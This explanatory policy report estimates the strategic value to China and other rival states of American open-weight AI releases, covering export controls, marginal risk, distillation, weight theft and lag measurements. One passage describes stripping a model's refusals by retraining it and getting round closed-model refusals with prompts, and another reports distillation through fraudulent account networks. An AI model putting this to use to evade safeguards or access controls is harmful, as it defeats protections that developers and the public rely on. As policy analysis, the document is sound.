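# The strategic value to a rival state of a released AI model it could not yet train

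## Open weights, rival states and the question

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in the United States, China and Europe publish such models, and foreign governments and AI labs can download them too. When an American company releases one, a strategic competitor of the United States may gain a capability it could not yet have built. The value of that capability depends on what the rival already has, whether it can run the model, what it would do with it, and how soon it would have reached the same level alone. China is the main case because it is the closest competitor to the United States in AI and the chief target of American controls on chips.

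### What weights are and where they come from

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers in those calculations. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. The developer feeds the model many examples, and an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them to reduce the model's errors.

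Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge and varied body of text, images or other data through the model. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of using it. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training takes a lot of skilled labour but usually far less computing than pretraining. A rival that downloads a base model therefore skips the stage that needs the most chips, and one that downloads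 a finished model skips both.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, also requires chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, as models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A rival that downloads the weights can get the gains from post-training, but it has to supply the extra computing itself. It also has to build or borrow the software around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access, and a set of weights doesn't include that software.

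### What a holder of weights can do

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers learned in training, and lets others use the model only through an app or an API, an interface for other software. Openness comes in degrees, and most models that the press calls "open source" are only open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training data and much of the code. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. A rival that downloads an open-weight model therefore gets a working model without full instructions for making the next one.

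Many releases also carry a licence. In his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) described conditions ranging from almost none (DeepSeek's models) to revenue thresholds and lists of forbidden uses (Meta's). He noted that many of these terms have never been tested in court. A foreign defence ministry has little reason to worry about such terms.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in a July 2024 report on widely available weights that users can run a released model on hardware they own or rent, without sharing any data with the developer. A customer of a closed service sends every question to the developer's servers, where the company can log it, refuse it or close the account. An intelligence agency with the weights can run the model on a network with no outside connection, so no American company learns what it asks.

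The holder of a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, and users of closed models sometimes get round the refusals with clever prompts. Someone with the weights has more reliable methods, such as retraining the model until it stops refusing or deleting the code that blocks harmful uses. One defence is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as up to ten times more effective against hostile retraining than protections added afterwards. A rival must then supply the missing knowledge itself, which may be a modest obstacle for a state with weapons laboratories.

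A military can retrain a general open-weight model on its own language, documents and equipment. NTIA judged that such customisation typically takes far less knowledge and computing power than training a model from scratch. Closed services allow a little of this, since some developers sell fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) through an API, but they set the terms and monitor the use. A paying user can also practise distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Closed weights therefore do not shut a rival out completely, but the developer can notice what the rival is doing and cut off access.

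Finally, the holder keeps the model for good. Hosting sites can remove a file, but they cannot delete the copies that people have already made. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer can correct a flaw in a closed model for every user at once, but if the model is open-weight, people can keep using the flawed version after the developer publishes a corrected one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern partly because release is irreversible and crosses borders.

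### Why a state might be able to use a model it could not train

Training a leading model takes chips, money, data and know-how, and a state can fall short on any of them. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Money is not enough if nobody will sell the state enough advanced chips, or if its engineers have never managed a training run that size. Once a developer has trained a model and released the weights, anyone who downloads them needs only enough hardware and skill to run it. That is much less than training requires, though the largest models are still hard to run.

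Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the machinery for making them, in order to constrain its AI development and high-end chip industry, as CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* explains. The controls also aim to hinder Beijing's policy of using commercial advances in chips and AI for military purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

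The Congressional Research Service lists open-source technology among the things that remain open to China. Open weights work against chip controls, because a published model gives a rival the result of a computation it may not have had the chips to perform. How much this helps depends on whether the rival is shorter of computing power for training or for inference. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese AI founders put their country's deficit in computing power at roughly two years. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* describes Chinese start-ups that struggle to serve their users and train their next models with the same limited stock of chips. A downloaded model saves them training but adds to the load on inference.

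### Two kinds of rival

A state with strong AI labs can do more with a released model than a state without them. Besides running the model, its labs can study the design, train the model further, and use it to generate data or write code for their own next model. China developed such labs quickly. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese labs built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and on its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). A little more than two years later, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that startled investors around the world. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Chinese labs now work close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips, and that some of their advances in architecture and training have become industry standards.

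Russia, Iran and North Korea are examples of the second kind. American export law often groups them with China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires companies seeking to sell certain chips to China to declare any remote users in all four countries, among others. This grouping is misleading for estimating a model's value to each state. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models from February 2023 to August 2026 includes no Russian, Iranian or North Korean entry. That is weak evidence, since a state could keep a good model to itself, but it fits the usual view that their labs are weaker. Such a state would gain mainly from using the model as is or with light adaptation, because it has less capacity to turn the weights into a better successor.

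An American release helps a weaker state such as Iran or North Korea only to the extent that it outperforms the Chinese models that state can already download. Weaker states therefore do not necessarily gain more from a given American release. In Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI*, a speaker estimated that Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities for a fraction of the cost.

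### The two positions

Some people argue that releases give a rival little of lasting value because the most capable models earn the most money, so their developers keep them closed. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", and the research group Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. On this view, a rival with good labs would soon match a released model anyway, so downloading it saves only a short wait. They also argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow, which is small when comparable weights are already public. Some add that withholding models has disadvantages too. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that American open models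 are critical to challenging Chinese ones.

Their opponents answer that a few months can matter a great deal when the technology moves this fast, especially if a rival's labs use the time to speed up their own research. A good model that armies and intelligence services can run in secret, without safeguards, may be enough for them even if it is not the best. The weights are also a base for further training, so a state that is short of chips can skip the stage that needs the most computing power and use its chips for the rest. Opponents can point to the Chinese labs that began with Llama. They can also point to a difficulty with marginal risk that the *International AI Safety Report* raises: each release may add an acceptable amount of risk, while the total grows large over a series of releases that no one can take back.

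### Where things stand in December 2026

For most of this debate, the released model was American and ahead of anything the rival had, but that is no longer usual. Lambert's timeline has eight entries for 2023 and 2024, four of them from Meta and two from DeepSeek. Of the ten entries since January 2025, nine are Chinese and the other is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) compared the leading models on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public since 4 November, led the open-weight models. Ergo, which Amazon had released two days before the comparison, led the American open-weight models but was about three months behind Kimi. A Chinese lab that downloaded Ergo on its first day therefore got a model that was weaker overall than one already available in China. Ergo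 may still be better at some particular task, be cheaper to run, or contain a design idea worth copying. Anyone who claims that its release helped China has to show which of these is true and how much it helps.

The answer could change with the next release, because the best closed American models remain ahead of both Kimi and Ergo, and an American company that published one would give Chinese labs something they lack. American companies have also become more willing to publish. Meta announced in August 2026 that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. The shortage of American chips in China has not eased. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived. By November, Nvidia had stopped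 selling AI chips to China altogether, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese policy is changing too. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to adopt a tiered system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models undergo a security review, and the most sensitive are restricted to domestic use. If that happens, China's own labs could still use Chinese technology, but Russia, Iran and North Korea might lose access to the best of it, which would make an American release more valuable to them than it is today.

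### The steps of the estimate

An estimate for a given model and a given rival has eight steps.

1. Establish the counterfactual, meaning what the rival would have had, and when, if the release had not happened. This includes its own models, other open-weight models and whatever access it has to closed ones.
2. Measure how far the released model is ahead of the rival's best, on the tasks that matter. A figure for the distance to the frontier, the most capable models in existence at a given date, has to specify whether it counts models that labs have not released.
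3. Check whether the rival has the chips to run the model, and for how many users or agents at once.
4. Work out what the rival's labs gain by training on top of the weights.
5. Work out what they gain by using the model to do AI research. Together with the previous step, this gives the counterfactual acceleration: how much sooner the labs reach a given milestone because of this release.
6. Consider military and intelligence uses, where secrecy and control may count for more than a high score.
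7. Consider offensive cyber capability separately, since an intruder who breaks in during a short lead may keep that access after the lead has gone.
8. Ask whether an advantage of the length found, from the release until the rival would have had equal capability by another route, is long enough to change anything that matters.

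## What the rival would have without the release

A released model is valuable to a rival only for what it adds to the rival's other ways of getting the same capability. American officials make this comparison in terms of marginal risk. Their fullest attempt is NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), written for President Biden.

### NTIA's marginal-risk test

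NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed.
2. It is greater for large general-purpose models than for smaller ones, or for ordinary tools such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models already public, because nobody can take those back.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

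In its section on geopolitical risks, NTIA said that "countries of concern" (it did not name China) could use American weights to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, perhaps substantially, and to get around the purpose of US chip controls. Companies there could put the money saved on training into products and marketing, and governments could put theirs into developing talent. Their engineers could also study a model's architecture, as labs had already done with Meta's Llama 2. In 2024 NTIA could still write that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made abroad, but this can no longer be safely assumed for China.

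This list of possible uses does not show how much a release adds. NTIA was much more cautious on that question, calling the marginal risk to military and intelligence research unknown. It also said that the trade-off between using American open models and relying on domestic research was uncertain and varied by country. It concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restricting open weights nor showed that restrictions would never be appropriate. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence of a new danger may appear only after the weights are released.

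NTIA advised the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. According to NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, estimates from the public ranged from about six months to a year and a half, while Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. The runway helps to estimate when a rival state could use the next comparable open-weight release, but the rival may reach the same capability sooner by another route.

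### Dating the rival's alternatives

To estimate when the rival could train a similar model itself, an analyst can start with its labs' best current model and project forward from the time they needed for their last comparable improvement, allowing for their supply of chips. The estimate can easily be wrong by months. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it said the model performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced widely available model (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). An analyst who had added Epoch AI's average lag of four months to Fable's launch in June would have expected such a model in October. If Moonshot's description is right, that forecast would have been nearly three months late. Labs also test models privately before they announce them, so a release date is only the latest date by which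 the lab could have gained the capability.

Another open-weight release is the easiest alternative to put a date on if it has already happened. Anyone can check when the weights were published and compare that model with the new one. If it is as good, the rival's wait is zero and the other routes hardly matter. Future releases are much less certain, because developers delay or drop releases they have announced and a government may intervene, as Beijing might under the tiered system described earlier. An analyst can use the usual lag between closed and open models for a default date and revise it when a developer makes a firm commitment.

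A rival could normally get paid or covert access to a closed service from the day it opened, but how much access and on what terms is uncertain. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers offer access through networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced accounts as the company banned them. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated groups that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations, and NTIA observed that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available.

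A small team that doesn't mind being watched may therefore have had equal capability since the closed model's launch, but an air force that needs a model on an isolated network cannot get it this way. The date when China would have had the capability without the release depends on the use, so a single estimate for the whole country will be wrong for some users.

### Distillation

A rival lab with access to a closed model can also distil it. The earliest it could finish is the closed model's launch date plus the time needed to collect the outputs, train on them and test the result. To match the released model this way, the lab needs a closed model that is at least as good.

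Anthropic said on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it also named Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the combined total at at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts, and describes these figures as Anthropic's allegations.

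| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same behaviour. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces worked solutions for training another model. In others, it had Claude grade answers against criteria so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

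Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's campaign was running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. So a rival can begin collecting a closed model's outputs almost as soon as it launches, and most of the delay comes from the training afterwards.

The disclosures are good evidence that labs collected a lot of material, but weak evidence of what they gained from it. Anthropic counted exchanges but could not measure how much they improved anyone's model. It still concluded that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. SCSP, which is also worried about the practice, says that benchmark scores cannot separate a lab's own progress from gains due to distillation.

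The dispute over Kimi K3 has the same gap. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on 22 July 2026, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether there had been enough time. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot had a little over five weeks to use its outputs. That is probably too short to pretrain a model of K3's size on Fable's answers, but it might be enough to add some of them in post-training. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI,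 said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems.

On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That is a fair argument against the idea that K3 was mainly a copy of Fable, but it is not a response to Anthropic's February charge that Moonshot had been collecting Claude's outputs for months.

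A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of those papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying heavily on the method could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

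In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He accepts that it helped Chinese labs get their models started on reasoning. But he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating swarms of agents. He expects that ending the fraudulent distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

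Fedasiuk's view fits the public evidence better than the official's does. His examples show that the labs do original work, but not how much distillation contributes. Training the same model with and without the American outputs would measure this, but nobody has published that experiment. Until someone does, the date for this route needs a wide range, including the possibility that the student never catches up on the task in question. The past pace of Chinese labs already includes whatever they gained from distillation, so an analyst who projects that pace forward and then subtracts a few months for distillation counts it twice.

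### Theft of weights

A rival could steal the weights of a closed model by breaking into the developer's network or recruiting an employee. It would then have everything a release provides and perhaps more, since the stolen model might be better than any model its developer would release. A theft can't be forecast by projecting a trend, as a lab's progress can. The thief also has good reason to keep it secret, and the victim may not know it happened.

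Model weights sometimes leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone had posted them online. But Meta had shared those weights with a large group of outsiders, so the leak is little evidence of how well a company guards a model it shares with nobody.

It is practical to give theft a probability and calculate the release's value to the rival with and without it. The probability is a judgement about the developer's security and the rival's spies, and outsiders can defend only a broad range. Treating theft as certain would mean assuming that every release is harmless. It would also overlook the difference in who gets the model, since an intelligence service that has stolen the weights may keep them to itself to protect its source, whereas anyone in the country can use a public release.

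### Calculating the duration of advantage

With a date for each route, the rest is subtraction:

duration of advantage = max(0, earliest date of equal capability by any other route − release date)

This formula is a simple accounting of dates, not a published model, and it is only as accurate as the dates used. Taking the maximum with zero sets the advantage to zero if the rival already had an equal model, since a release cannot give it a negative advantage. "Equal" means equal for a particular use, and a route counts only if the rival can use it for that purpose at the required scale.

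This example considers what 100,000 software engineers in a rival state would gain if an American company published a coding model on 1 March 2027. All dates are invented.

| Other route | Best estimate | Range | Usable by 100,000 engineers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own labs | 1 September 2027 | 1 July to 1 December | yes |
| Another open-weight release | 15 July 2027 | 1 June to 1 October | yes |
| Covert access to a closed service | 1 November 2026 | known to the day | no, too few accounts |
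| Distillation | 1 August 2027 | 15 June to never | yes |
| Theft of weights | no date | 5% chance that it has already happened | yes, if the state shares them |

The earliest usable date is 15 July, so the advantage lasts about four and a half months. It would last three months if every route fell at the early end of its range, and seven if every route fell at the late end. Allowing for a 5% chance that the rival already holds equally good stolen weights and would share them lowers the central estimate to about 4.3 months.

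If the user is instead a team of twenty that doesn't need secrecy, the release gives them no advantage, because covert access is enough for them and they have had it since November 2026. The user in the previous example gains four and a half months from the same release.

When dates are uncertain, it is safer to run the formula over the whole range of dates than to use a single best estimate for each. Single estimates tend to overstate the advantage when several routes are open. If two independent routes are each equally likely to deliver in three months or in nine, each takes six months on average. But there is a three-in-four chance that at least one delivers in three, so the average wait for the earlier one is four and a half months. Single estimates can also understate the advantage, because the formula counts it as zero when the alternative arrives before the release. If the alternative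 is equally likely to arrive two months before the release or two months after it, the average advantage is one month, although the average difference between the dates is zero.

### The foreign availability test

US export law has long contained a similar comparison. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a controlled item has "foreign availability" if a country can get something of comparable quality from a non-American source, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The reasoning is that if buyers can go elsewhere, a control achieves little but still costs American sellers money.

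The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to consider three factors before controlling an emerging technology: its development in foreign countries, the control's effect on development in the United States, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean (2025) applies these factors to AI in *AI Export Controls* and concludes that many controls on software would be ineffective. She notes that the existing ones cover only niche, closed-weight AI.

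The requirement of comparable quality applies directly to a released model. Quantity matters less for weights than for machine tools or chips, because one foreign open-weight model can supply everyone who has the hardware to run it. It still matters when the alternative is a closed service reached through resellers. The regulations also disregard American alternatives, which makes sense for judging a control on American exports. But an estimate of what a rival gains has to include them, because a Chinese lab can download an already released American model as easily as a French one.

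The larger difference is that foreign availability leads to a yes-or-no decision about a control, while the duration formula gives a length of time. If a comparable Chinese model is due in six weeks, a regulator may correctly find that no foreign equivalent exists today, even though the American release may give China the capability only six weeks sooner.

### Where estimates go wrong

The effect of a release is what a rival's military could do with the new model that it could not do otherwise. The most common mistake is to count everything the military could do with the model. For Amazon's Ergo, that would include everything that Chinese engineers could already do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

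People who want to play down a release tend to make the opposite mistake and count routes that the rival cannot use at scale. Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to SCSP, or about 640,000 a day. Shared among 100,000 engineers, that would be roughly six daily questions each, far too few for people who work with coding agents all day, so the access would be a negligible substitute for a released model. It can still be valuable to the rival, because 28.8 million exchanges is a lot of training data for its next model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was making one expensive query do repeated work, AsiaOne reports.

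A model's release also affects when later models appear, because American and Chinese developers build on each other's open weights. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Many Chinese labs began with Llama, so the date when one of them matched a later Llama doesn't show when it would have done so if Meta had published nothing. Using the historical dates as the counterfactual therefore understates the importance of the original release.

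A release can also lead competitors to publish their own models earlier, to keep their users, or later, if a lab decides that a good free model already exists and uses its chips for something else. An analyst can seldom date these reactions, but can check whether the model chosen as the rival's alternative was built on the release or on an earlier model from the same family, and exclude it if it was.

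## How far the released model is ahead of the rival's own

Analysts usually estimate when a rival would reach a capability on its own by starting from a published estimate of how far one group of models trails another. In 2026, such estimates for Chinese and open-weight models ranged from zero to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in method, so an estimate is of little use unless the analyst knows how it was made.

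### Points and months

A gap between two models can be a difference in score or a lag in time. A score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and is often the percentage the model gets right. Score differences are hard to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. A gap of that size may represent months of work when strong models score close together near the top of a test.

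Scores also stop being comparable when a tester changes the tests. In April 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 on its Intelligence Index, according to its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The newer and stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro scores only 46 in the company's comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, which uses version 5.0.1 of the index and a different set of tests.

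A lag in time is easier to interpret than a gap in scores because a day means the same on every test, and the formula for the duration of advantage already uses dates. The usual method, date matching, finds the first model that reached a given model's score and counts the days between the two releases. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached the same level on 12 September 2024, so R1 was 130 days behind.

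### One scale for many tests

A benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, so no single test can track progress over several years. The main indices combine many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from human exams. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may be more able than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. If enough students take exams that share questions, a statistician can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre for AI, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

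In the version that CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model of ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

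On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds. It should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time, and about 60% of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it 10% of the time. On a task that DeepSeek's model gets right 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would get 99.6%, and few users would notice the difference.

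The fourteenfold figure applies to a single task. A whole benchmark usually shows a smaller ratio because it includes tasks both models can do easily and tasks neither can do. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were a little over four times as high.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming anything about how fast AI improves. The units are arbitrary, but Epoch AI says that a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of the METR time horizon when the index launched. This measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

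### What the measurements found

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since 1 January. The average gap in ECI score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch's previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a lag of three months. To measure the lag in the 2026 analysis, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times on randomly resampled scores and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs.

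Raschka measured the lag of individual models instead of an average. For each one, he counted the time from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Progress Index to the day the open model's weights became public. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as another item response theory estimate.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model first at that score | Lag |
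|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 27 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 175 days |

These lags are measured at release, and they grow until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed.

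CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was much longer, at about eight months. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were held out, so developers should not have been able to train on their tasks. These were a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 problems and PortBench, a test built by CAISI that requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw any results and gave each field equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. On Artificial Analysis's index, the same model scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, but that gap in points doesn't show how many months behind the model was.

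The lag was shorter, at about six months, for the next leading Chinese model that CAISI assessed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight and closed models on 17 separate benchmarks rather than on a combined scale. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. From about 110 such crossings, it finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

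### One model, several lags

Estimates of a single model's lag can vary widely, as they do for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a front-end coding test run by the evaluator Arena, so it had no lag on that measure. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 then applied several other methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

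| Measure for Kimi K3 | Lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | none |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
| ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of this. K3 is unusually good at front-end coding, which means building web pages and user interfaces. It is also strong at agent work and short coding problems, which according to scaling01 made up 58% of the Intelligence Index. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing, of which 24 tested vision or agent work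 and none was a serious test of advanced mathematics. Even on this selection, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single number because a single number hides which capabilities the open models have matched. The gap also varies widely in other fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and by six to seven months in cyber capability. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. Both open and closed models could handle tasks of under eight hours and neither could handle tasks of more than twelve, so the closed models' lead mattered only for tasks in between. A rival whose work consists of two-hour tasks would gain very little from a model that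 was four months ahead on this measure.

### Steps in the frontier

Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the best available score rises in steps. Near a step, a small difference in score can change the lag measured by date matching by months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro four days later. In Epoch AI's table, K2.6 scores 151.0 and V4 Pro 149.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The first model to reach 149.2 was GPT-5, in August 2025, so V4 Pro was eight and a half months behind. K2.6 scored just above GPT-5 and its Pro version, and the first model to reach its level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November. K2.6 was therefore five months behind, three and a half months less than V4 Pro.

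CAISI and Epoch largely agree about DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch's scores also point to GPT-5 as its equivalent, with nearly the same lag. The two seem to conflict mostly because Epoch's average lag of four months describes the best open-weight model on each day, and V4 Pro was never the best on the ECI.

To allow for these steps, scaling01 reports two figures. The first is a range set by the frontier models that score just below and just above the lagging model. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, which gives the 4.4 to 5.3 months in the table. That calculation used a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. Epoch later put it at 157.3, which is still between the same two models. The second figure, which scaling01 prefers, comes from fitting a trend line to each country's best models. The trend line smooths out the steps, but it would also smooth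 out a real jump by a Chinese lab, which K3 may have been.

### Four months or seven

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an 8-point gap takes almost seven months (8/14 of a year) to cross, which casts doubt on Epoch's headline lag.

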